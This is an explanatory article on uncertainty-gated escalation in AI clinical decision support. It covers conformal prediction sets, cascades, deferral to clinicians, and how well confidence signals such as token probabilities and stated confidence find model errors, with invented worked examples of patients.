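# Uncertainty-gated escalation in AI clinical decision support

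## What uncertainty-gated escalation is and why it is used

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Uncertainty-gated escalation is a way to organise this software so that a model that is cheap to run assesses every case, and a slower or more expensive second stage runs only when the first model's output is uncertain. In recent systems the first model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text that answers questions in words, but it can also be a neural network that classifies x-rays.

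In a hypothetical case, a patient has chest pain that worsens on breathing in. The first-pass model assigns a probability of 0.62 to a blood clot in the lung, 0.30 to pneumonia, 0.05 to inflammation around the heart and 0.03 to a strained muscle. The system keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10. That leaves the clot and pneumonia, so the case goes to the second stage. For another patient, the model assigns 0.95 to pneumonia and no more than 0.03 to anything else. Only pneumonia remains, so the system accepts it immediately. These figures are invented, but the procedure follows *ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose system accepts an answer when one diagnosis is left and escalates when there are several.

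The list of surviving diagnoses is called the prediction set, and this example uses its size as the uncertainty signal. Other possible signals include the highest probability the model gives any diagnosis and how often its answer changes when the question is repeated. A threshold sets how much uncertainty is acceptable. The signal and threshold together form the gate, the rule that either accepts the first-pass answer or escalates the case. Cases whose first-pass answer is accepted are called retained cases. Escalated cases get their final answer from the second stage, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases that are escalated.

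Designers have used three kinds of second stage. The first is more computation by a single model, through either longer reasoning or a larger model. The second is a panel, in which several models, or several copies of one model with different specialist roles, examine the case and then vote, debate or report to a chair. The third is a clinician. A system can also use these in sequence. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that starts with a small model, followed by a larger model and then a human expert. It uses one rule for passing a case to the larger model and a separate rule for passing it to the expert.

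### Why the second stage does not run on every case

The usual reason for gating escalation is to save time and computation. Zhao and colleagues timed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. A single call took 2.1 seconds and got 48.6% of the questions right. Two panel systems built on the same model, ColaCare and MedAgents, took 98.3 and 113.4 seconds and got 60.8% and 58.8% right. The panels therefore took roughly fifty times as long and improved accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. A gated system runs the first pass on every case and the second stage only on escalated cases. With MedAgents as the second stage and 30% of cases escalated, the average case would take about 36 seconds.

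The saving is worthwhile only if most cases would have gained little from the panel. Zhao and colleagues assert this, but average accuracies cannot show how many individual answers changed, and a hospital might well consider 12 points of accuracy worth two minutes. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested twelve current models on 3,076 medical questions and compared their answers to each one. All twelve were right on 47.1% of the questions and all twelve were wrong on 3.5%, so on about half the questions, adding a second model from the pool could not have corrected a wrong answer. A majority vote of all twelve cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the single model. The best committee of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the single model's cost, but the researchers picked it with hindsight.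 They recommend consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain.

Those questions were multiple-choice. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices from the three question sets that allowed it, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The share of easy questions is therefore probably much smaller when clinicians ask open questions.

In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) studied 2,000 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. They found that simple cases produced the same diagnoses however the prompt was framed, while minor changes to the prompt altered the diagnoses for complex cases. They also compared a single language model with a panel of fixed specialist roles, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses diagnoses or adds false ones. The panel raised the score from 78.7 to 82.8 with Llama-3.1-70B but made no useful difference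 with GPT-OSS-20B (75.5, against 75.8 for the single model).

The slowdown from using a panel can be far smaller than fiftyfold. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, a 2026 paper on explaining check-up results to patients, the multi-agent version cost 2.02 times as much per query as the single agent but took only 1.31 times as long, because its agents ran at the same time. Adding a gate in front of a panel like that would save little.

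When the second stage is a clinician, the clinician's attention is the scarce resource. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, argue that a good imaging model performs as expected on the vast majority of cases, and that a department can typically read the small remainder manually. The difficulty is identifying which cases need manual reading.

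### Routing, urgency and universal review

A gated system is a cascade, usually with two steps. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes a cascade, which starts with a small model and moves to a larger one when the first answer looks inadequate, from a router. A router also sends some cases to a cheap model and others to an expensive one, but it chooses before any model has answered. RouteLLM, one of the paper's examples of a router, estimates from the query alone whether a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one.

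Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) point out in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* that a router's choice is final and depends on a forecast of how a model will do on a query it has not yet seen. A cascade's gate has more information than a router because it judges an answer that already exists. However, the operator must run the first stage on every case, including those that were always going to need the second.

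Zhao and colleagues call their gate "triage", which can also cause confusion because in an emergency department triage means ranking patients by how soon they need care. An electrocardiogram with textbook signs of a heart attack leaves little doubt about the diagnosis, but the patient needs care immediately. A mild rash may be either of two conditions that the same cream treats. A gate that responds only to uncertainty will retain the heart attack case and escalate the rash, so a hospital needs a separate rule for urgency. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources that shows probability and severity separately, ranking diagnoses by probability and adding a severity label to each. The system's probabilities were least reliable for conditions in the most severe class, so a gate built on them would be weakest where errors do the most harm.

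In a third arrangement, a clinician reviews every case. Lundström and Lindvall call this interactive verification when the radiologist or pathologist checks the software's result while working up the case, and they distinguish it from methods that send only flagged cases back to manual reading. They worry that checking every result can cancel the time saved, or even add to the workload. But it gives a clinician the chance to catch mistakes the software made with high confidence, which would be missed if clinicians saw only the escalated cases. Universal review can also be combined with gating. For example, a doctor may sign off every answer while a panel of models runs only on the uncertain ones. The gate then limits computing but leaves the doctor's workload much the same.

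### Where the design comes from

The oldest element is the option to give no answer. Chow studied it from the 1950s for machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear character instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Ha (1997) studied a softer version, in which the machine drops only the least likely classes and counts as correct if the true class is among those left. Its output closely resembles the modern prediction set.

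*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed and separates two reasons for rejecting a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot distinguish between the candidate answers, as with the clot and the pneumonia. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. A gate based on the model's own probabilities works better for ambiguity than for novelty, because models often extrapolate badly to unfamiliar cases and may still assign high probabilities to their answers.

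Where earlier systems gave no answer, cascades made a second, better-equipped attempt. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is an early example with language models. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes FrugalGPT as learning both the order in which its models run and a scorer that determines whether to return the current answer or continue to the next model.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addressed the possibility that the second decision-maker is worse than the first. It proposed "learning to defer", in which training takes account of the strengths and weaknesses of whoever receives the case. For example, if a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The paper proved that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the second decision-maker does equally well on every example. Most gates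 described as uncertainty-based implicitly assume this, since they measure the first-pass model's uncertainty but not the second stage's competence.

Medical researchers tested these ideas before language models became dominant in the field. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks per task. They fed the networks' predictions and measures of their uncertainty to another network, which either diagnosed the patient or deferred to an expert. When detecting fluid around the lungs on chest x-rays, this system deferred 36% of patients, while a version without the uncertainty measures deferred 69% for the same F1 score on the patients it diagnosed itself. A simple threshold on disagreement among the 50 networks worked almost as well for finding heart attacks from discharge summaries, deferring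 51% of patients compared with the full system's 49%. The threshold was unusable on a third task, predicting whether patients had other chronic illnesses, because the networks gave many patients the wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction separately in the 1990s (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*). The method uses past labelled cases to build prediction sets that contain the true answer at a chosen average rate, provided the past and new cases are statistically interchangeable. If a doctor chooses 95% and the output for a patient is "disease B or disease D", the doctor knows which two diseases further tests should distinguish.

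In 2025, researchers combined these lines of work in medical language-model systems. Fanconi and van der Schaar added a human expert to a cascade, and Zhao and colleagues used the size of a conformal prediction set to decide when to call a panel.

### Measuring a gate

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. The same measures apply to a gate if "ill" means that the first-pass answer is wrong. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong:

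| First-pass answer | Escalated | Retained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The gate escalates 70 of the 100 errors, a sensitivity of 70%, and retains 720 of the 900 correct answers, a specificity of 80%. The escalation rate is 25%. Among retained cases, the error rate is 30 in 750, or 4%, compared with 10% for the model without a gate. The 30 retained errors are missed escalations, and the 180 escalated correct answers are unnecessary ones.

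All of these figures change when the operator moves the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the uncertainty signal across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error shows more uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which Bellotti and Zhao explain with rain forecasts. If a forecaster gives a chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days, the probabilities are well calibrated if it rains on 38 of those days, but not if it rains on 20. A model can rank its errors well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every uncertainty value from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking unchanged, but the values no longer match how often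 the model is wrong.

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. In conformal prediction, it is the share of cases whose prediction set contains the correct answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a benchmark of uncertainty in medical language models, uses it that way. In work on models that may abstain, it often means the retained share, or the share of cases that the model answers itself. The two can differ widely. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports tests of two language models, Qwen and Jais, with a conformal coverage target of 90%, and both came within 0.6 percentage points of it. On the English questions, 23% of Qwen's prediction sets and 1% of Jais's held a single answer. A gate that accepts only single-answer sets would have retained those same shares of the questions.

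## Building the prediction set and deciding that it is ambiguous

In the chest-pain example, the system kept every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10, which was an arbitrary threshold. Conformal prediction instead calculates the threshold from past cases. The threshold determines how many prediction sets contain a single diagnosis, and therefore how many cases the gate does not escalate.

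### Calculating the threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents as a short calculation that works on top of any trained model. It requires a calibration set of cases with known diagnoses that were not used to train the model. The operator also chooses a target error rate, α, which is the highest average rate at which the prediction sets may omit the true diagnosis.

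The model first assesses every calibration case. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which measures how wrong the model was and equals one minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had appendicitis and the model gave appendicitis a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.10. If the model gave it only 0.15, the score is 0.85.

With n calibration cases, the operator sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

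⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. That score is the cut-off, q̂. For a new patient, the system calculates one minus the probability of each candidate diagnosis and keeps those that score no higher than q̂. This is the same as keeping every diagnosis with a probability of at least t = 1 − q̂, so t is the label threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and chooses α = 0.05. Then q̂ is the 95th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.80, then t = 0.20, and in 95 of the 99 cases the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.20. If the hospital chooses α = 0.20 instead, q̂ is the 80th smallest score, which might be 0.40, giving t = 0.60. Tolerating more misses raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets smaller.

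An image classifier produces a probability for every label, but a designer using a language model has to choose how to obtain the probabilities. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, took the scores that LLaMA-13B computed internally for the answer letters A to D, converted them to probabilities and averaged them over ten prompts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, asked three language models to write down a probability for every answer option and averaged the figures. *Mind the Gap* put the same question to a model several times and used the share of runs that chose each option. The same calculation can use probabilities from any of the three methods, but the resulting sets differ in size.

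### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Roughly, nothing sets the new patient apart from the 99 earlier ones. The new patient's true diagnosis is not yet known, but its score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. If it is, it is no higher than q̂, the 95th smallest calibration score, and the true diagnosis is in the set.

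For any n and α, the same argument gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new patient. If no two scores are equal, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are hardly more cautious than the operator asked for. Equal scores can push coverage higher, and they are common when the probabilities come from, say, ten repeated runs, because the scores can then take only eleven values.

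The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, because the proof uses only the rank of the new score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the true one at the promised rate. Such sets are useless even though they meet the guarantee. The guarantee fails if the new patient comes from a different population than the calibration cases.

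If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the formula gives a position beyond the last score. The cut-off is then infinite, so every set contains every diagnosis and the gate would escalate every patient. With 99 calibration cases, this happens for any α below 0.01.

### Two patients with abdominal pain

*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses among four causes of abdominal symptoms: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and pancreatitis. The table applies the two thresholds from the hospital above to invented probabilities for these four diagnoses.

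| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Cholecystitis | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Diverticulitis | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Set when q̂ = 0.80 (t = 0.20) | appendicitis | appendicitis, cholecystitis |
| Set when q̂ = 0.40 (t = 0.60) | appendicitis | empty |

At t = 0.20, the gate works as intended. It accepts appendicitis for patient A and escalates patient B, passing the second stage two diagnoses that an ultrasound scan might distinguish. At t = 0.60, patient A's result is unchanged, but patient B's set is empty because neither leading diagnosis reaches the threshold. The model's probabilities for patient B have not changed, but a gate that escalates only when the set contains more than one diagnosis no longer escalates the case.

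The sets can only contain diagnoses from the list. If patient B has an ectopic pregnancy, no threshold will put it in the set.

### The exact condition for a singleton

Call the highest probability p₁ and the second highest p₂. The set is a singleton when p₁ reaches t and p₂ does not:

p₂ < t ≤ p₁

The prediction set is ambiguous when the second-highest probability, p₂, is at least t, and empty when the highest, p₁, is below t. Wang and colleagues prove both conditions. They also prove that the set can hold at most 1/t labels, because each label in it has a probability of at least t and the probabilities add up to one. At t = 0.20 the limit is five labels. When t exceeds 0.5, every set has one label or none, so a gate that escalates only sets with more than one label never escalates a case.

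The gate is more likely to stop working with a good first-pass model than with a poor one. The threshold passes one half once the model assigns the true diagnosis a probability above one half in about 1 − α of the calibration cases. With α = 0.10, nine cases in ten is enough. A hospital could therefore install a better model, recalibrate correctly, and find that its gate no longer worked.

The problem is visible in results from Wang and colleagues, whose three models answered ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, with α set to 0.10. Before the models had seen each other's answers, 92.0% of the sets were singletons and the average set held 0.92 labels. There were therefore almost no sets with two labels, and nearly all of the other 8% must have been empty. After one round of discussion the cut-off was 0.359, which puts t at 0.641. No set could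 then hold two labels, so the average size of 0.96 means that about 4% were empty. A "more than one" gate would have accepted or ignored all of these empty sets. The researchers' own policy avoids this gap by sending ambiguous sets to a person along with the shortlist, and empty sets to a full manual review.

Researchers disagree about what an empty set means. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a sign of novelty, meaning that the case is unlike the ones the model knows. An example in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) fits that reading. Gammerman and Vovk tested a classifier on handwritten digits and measured how well each of the ten possible labels fitted the earlier examples. For one oddly written 6, no label fitted well enough to stay in the set at α = 0.05, and the classifier's best guess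 was 4.

But the digit classifier used a different score. With one minus the probability, an empty set only means that the top probability is below t, which can happen to an ordinary patient with two plausible diagnoses, such as patient B. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), which introduced sets of this kind, warns that the empty region includes ambiguous cases, such as those where two labels each have a probability near one half. An empty set is therefore good evidence that the model has no confident answer, which is all the gate has to detect, but poor evidence that the case is strange.

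The same paper suggests filling each empty set with the answer of an ordinary classifier. Adding a label never removes the true one, so coverage can only improve. But this is harmful for a gate, because patient B's empty set becomes "appendicitis" and looks just like patient A's, even though the model gives patient B only a 0.52 probability of appendicitis. The safe rule is to leave empty sets empty and escalate every case whose set does not contain exactly one label.

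### Why the singleton rate rises and then falls

A larger α makes the sets smaller, but it reduces escalations only up to a point. As α grows, t rises, and each patient has a singleton only while t is above p₂ and no higher than p₁. That range runs from just above 0.07 to 0.86 for patient A and from just above 0.38 to 0.52 for patient B.

| Label threshold t | Patient A's set | Patient B's set | Singletons |
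|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 diagnoses | 4 diagnoses | 0 of 2 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | empty | 1 of 2 |
| 0.90 | empty | empty | 0 of 2 |

In Gammerman and Vovk's example of a real patient with acute abdominal pain, the prediction set shrank as α rose. It contained five diagnoses at α = 0.01, cholecystitis and dyspepsia (indigestion) at 0.05, and only dyspepsia at 0.10. At a high enough α, the set would have been empty.

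The peak can be low. In one test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, on a two-class chemistry dataset with a very simple classifier, singletons made up at most about 40% of the sets at any α. At least about 60% of the cases therefore had to be rejected or, in a gated system, escalated. They also note that the same rejection rate can occur at two values of α, one on each side of the peak. The smaller value gives the lower error rate, so there is no reason to operate beyond the peak, but an operator who looks only at the escalation rate could do so by accident.

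A very small α is also a problem, because a few confident mistakes in the calibration set can then make a gate escalate almost everything. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment at α = 0.01, where the cut-off depends on the worst 1% of calibration cases. In those cases the models were confidently wrong and gave the right answer a probability near zero, which pushed q̂ towards 1 and t towards 0. In many subjects the sets grew to include nearly all ten options. Discussion made this worse because it made the models more confident, including when they were wrong.

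### What the guarantee covers

Coverage of 95% is an average over all cases. It does not mean that 95% of the accepted answers are right. Out of 1,000 patients with α = 0.05, about 50 sets at most will miss the true diagnosis. If 500 of the sets are singletons and all 50 misses fall among them, then 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 200 are singletons, the figure could be 25%. In general,

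retained-case error ≤ α / singleton share

The worst case is more plausible than it may seem. A set with three of the four abdominal diagnoses misses only when the fourth is correct, so most misses will be in the small sets.

Empty sets relax the bound somewhat. Each of them counts as a miss, since it cannot contain the true diagnosis, and so it uses up part of α. If 20 of the 1,000 sets are empty, at most 30 singletons can be wrong, and with 500 singletons the retained-case error is at most 6%. For problems with only two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove that the error rate among singletons is exactly

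(α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

because a set with both labels is never wrong. With more than two labels the expression is an upper limit, since ambiguous sets can miss too. Its attraction is that an operator can estimate it by counting sets, before anyone knows the true diagnoses. The formula assumes continual recalibration, however. If a hospital calibrates once and keeps the cut-off, as most probably would, it needs a correction that matters most when the calibration set is small.

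On the mathematics questions, with α = 0.10 and before any discussion, the prediction sets missed the right answer 11.4% of the time, slightly above the 10% target. Most of these misses were empty sets (about 8 of the 11.4 percentage points), and 96.1% of the singletons were correct.

On the health questions in the same study, however, singletons were less reliable than the sets as a whole. At α = 0.05, 20.3% of the sets were singletons, and 91.6% of these were correct, whereas 96.3% of all sets contained the right answer. The coverage guarantee therefore held, but 8.4% of the accepted answers were wrong. The bound allows an error rate of almost 25% at this singleton share, though a reader might expect α = 0.05 to limit it to 5%. In the other seven subjects, between 96.4% and 100% of singletons were correct. The difference may be due to chance, since the health result rests on about 7 errors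 in 83 singletons.

Other results are similarly mixed. Kumar and colleagues tested 16 exam subjects, including anatomy and clinical knowledge, and in most of them singletons contained the right answer close to the target 90% of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports singletons that did better than the target, but argues against relying on this because conformal prediction neither guarantees nor controls the accuracy of small sets. It recommends methods that directly control the error rate among accepted cases. The objection seems right for a gate whose main purpose is to limit errors among retained cases. The conformal set adds a shortlist for the second stage, with a known chance of containing the true diagnosis.

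Averaging can also hide poor results for one kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, with 90% and 10% of the people. If the sets always contain the true label in the larger group and never in the smaller, overall coverage still meets a 90% target. Real differences are milder. For diagnosis questions in *Mind the Gap*, where expected coverage was around 90%, actual coverage was 85.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 95.3% for DeepSeek-R1-70B. The sets averaged only 1.09 and 1.19 options, respectively, so a singleton gate would have retained most of the questions for either model.

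### Variants and what they change for a gate

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the basic method gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets aim to correct this by using a different score. The score is the sum of the diagnoses' probabilities, from the most probable diagnosis down to and including the true one. If patient B turns out to have cholecystitis, the score is 0.52 + 0.38 = 0.90. The operator finds q̂ as before. For a new patient, the system adds diagnoses to the set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches q̂.

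In this form the set always contains at least one diagnosis, but that doesn't fully solve the problem of empty sets, because the gate now accepts a case whenever p₁ reaches q̂, whatever the runner-up's probability. If q̂ were 0.40, patient B would get a singleton. Such a low q̂ is unlikely with a confident model. When a model gives 0.98 to a correct diagnosis, that case's adaptive score is 0.98, and if more than a few percent of calibration cases score at least that high, q̂ will be at least 0.98. Patient A, at 0.86, would then have an ambiguous set. Switching to adaptive sets to treat hard cases more fairly is therefore likely to change the escalation rate, and may raise it sharply.

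*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a score designed to balance small sets with a high share of singletons, at the same coverage. This means a gate escalates fewer cases, but it doesn't necessarily reduce errors, because wrong singletons may still make up as much as α of all cases.

Class-conditional calibration sets a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only the calibration cases with that diagnosis. The coverage guarantee then holds within each diagnosis, which matters when one of them is rare. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 3,434 participants in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and 171 were in a mixed "atypical" group with atypical parkinsonism and other neurological conditions. A median of 75.6% of the entries in the records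 were missing. When the model had to name one category, it was right for 89.3% of all records but only 10.3% of those in the atypical group. With a separate cut-off for each category, the prediction sets included "atypical" for 98.1% of the people in that group.

The improvement came with large sets, which held 1.846 of the three categories on average. At least 42% of them therefore cannot have been singletons, and a gate on these sets would escalate those records. The sets were large partly because there were few atypical cases. Each calibration set contained a fifth of the participants, or about 34 from the atypical group. With α = 0.05 for that group, the formula selects the 34th smallest of 34 scores, which is the score of the person the model did worst on. That score became the cut-off for the whole group, so "atypical" stayed in many sets where it did not belong.

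With class-conditional sets, each diagnosis has its own cut-off, so the only label in a set may not be the most probable diagnosis. The gate should therefore check that the label is the most probable one, as well as count the labels. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.60 for appendicitis, 0.50 for cholecystitis, 0.10 for diverticulitis and 0.03 for pancreatitis. Patient B's set then contains only pancreatitis, the least likely diagnosis, with a probability of 0.04, and a gate that only counts labels would accept the case. Other variants adjust the cut-off to the patient instead of the diagnosis, for example by calibrating on retrieved similar cases.

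*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reverses the procedure by fixing the size of the set and letting the error level vary from case to case, because a doctor often has time to consider only three or four diagnoses. A gate could use the same idea by fixing the size at one, which would rule out empty sets, and escalating whenever the resulting error level is too high.

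All these methods assume that each patient has one correct label. Many patients have several conditions at once, and for them the size of the set no longer indicates ambiguity. A person with an old heart attack and a conduction block should have two entries. Conformal risk control deals with this by limiting an average loss in place of the chance of a miss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, used it on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 electrocardiograms, with 23 possible findings. Their loss is the share of a patient's true findings that the set leaves out, so a patient with four findings, of which the set contains three, has a loss of 0.25. They choose the largest threshold t that satisfies

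(n × average calibration loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the average loss on those cases may be at most 0.0991. The "+ 1" counts the new patient as a case in which the set missed everything.

At α = 0.10 the sets held 2.92 findings on average. A singleton gate would be meaningless here, and raising t above one half would not limit the sets to one entry, because the findings have separate probabilities that do not add up to one. Pham and colleagues therefore rank the recordings by a credibility score. They look up the most similar earlier recordings and measure how well these support each finding in the set. They divide the support for the least-supported finding by one plus the size of the set, then subtract one if the recording has a quality problem such as electrode noise. A gate could retain the recordings with the highest scores, but the limit on missed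 findings applies to all recordings together, not to the retained ones. The loss also counts every finding equally, so missing signs of an acute heart attack adds as much to it as missing a minor, non-specific change. The researchers leave separate limits for different findings to future studies.

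## Other signals of uncertainty and how well they find errors

Conformal prediction converts a model's scores into a list of diagnoses with a known miss rate, but it cannot improve the scores. Two patients with the same probabilities get the same list, even if the leading diagnosis is right for one and wrong for the other. If a model gave every patient 0.90 for one diagnosis and 0.10 for another, no calibration could help the gate tell the patients apart.

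How many errors a gate catches therefore depends on the score used to build the set. An operator can also skip the set and apply a threshold directly to the score. The two gates are equivalent when the label threshold t is above 0.5, because the set then contains a single label exactly when the highest probability is at least t.

### Probabilities from a single run

The simplest signal is the highest probability, p₁. The margin, p₁ − p₂, is the gap between the two leading diagnoses. Entropy takes in the whole list:

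H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability, and 2 bits when four diagnoses are equally likely. The table shows these signals for patients A and B from the previous section and for a new patient, C.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.86, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.52, 0.38, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Highest probability | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
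| Margin | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.79 | 1.45 | 1.76 |

The highest probability is the same for cases B and C. B is more uncertain by margin because the model has a strong second candidate, but C is more uncertain by entropy because the remaining probability is spread over three diagnoses. A gate that can escalate only one of them would escalate B if it used margin and C if it used entropy.

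Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the relevant token is the answer letter. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) recommends dividing the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all permitted answers. On non-medical classification tasks, this raised AUROC by up to 33.1%.

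*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models current in 2024 on 2,522 US licensing exam questions. Each model gave an answer letter and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The probability a model assigned to its answer letter detected errors with an AUROC that ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The confidence ratings of the same two models had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.70.

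For GPT-4o, the best threshold on letter probability would have retained about 72% of the questions and 13% of the errors, with 98% of the retained answers correct. The best threshold on the confidence rating would have retained about 62% of the questions and 26% of the errors, with 95% of the retained answers correct. The best probability threshold rounded to 100%, so the probability was useful for ranking answers but not as a literal chance of being right.

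Free-text diagnoses are harder to score because they usually contain several tokens. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which a model generated as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but that token made the rest of the name almost inevitable. The average probability was therefore 0.754, even though the model was very uncertain about the one token that determined the diagnosis.

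One way around this is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This requires one additional token. Xie and colleagues tested it on mathematics and general-knowledge questions with five models, and AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86.

Probabilities from recent models tend to be too extreme because most developers now finish training with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training teaches a model to match how often each continuation appears in its data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards better answers and keeps moving probability towards them even when their advantage is small. Further ordinary training of Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

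### Very small models

If the first-pass model is very small, its token probabilities may not reveal its errors. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters on five sets of non-medical questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, and it was just as low for wrong answers as for right ones. In one example, a model answered D with an entropy of 0.000, but when sampled five more times on the same question, it answered D, A, B, D and C.

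The finding needs checking before anyone relies on it. Each combination used only 20 to 50 questions. The example is also odd, because a model that gives D a probability above 0.999 should almost never produce A, B or C when sampled, so the two measurements may not describe the same distribution. Mudgal does not report AUROC either, and GPT-4o's threshold shows that probabilities can rank answers usefully even when they are all close to 1. But the direction of the finding agrees with Bentegeac and colleagues, who found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers less well in less accurate models. On exam questions from mainland China, Phi-3-Mini's AUROC was only 0.56.

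### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works through any chat interface, and a clinician can read the result. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls this the most practical method to deploy for these reasons, but adds that the numbers are poorly calibrated without further training.

The usual problem with stated confidence is that the numbers hardly vary. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test on children's wrist x-rays in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers when it saw a fracture and low numbers when it did not, so its confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave. It averaged 56.1 when right and 65.4 when wrong, so a gate that escalated low numbers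 would have been more likely to escalate a correct answer than a wrong one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in smaller text models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage.

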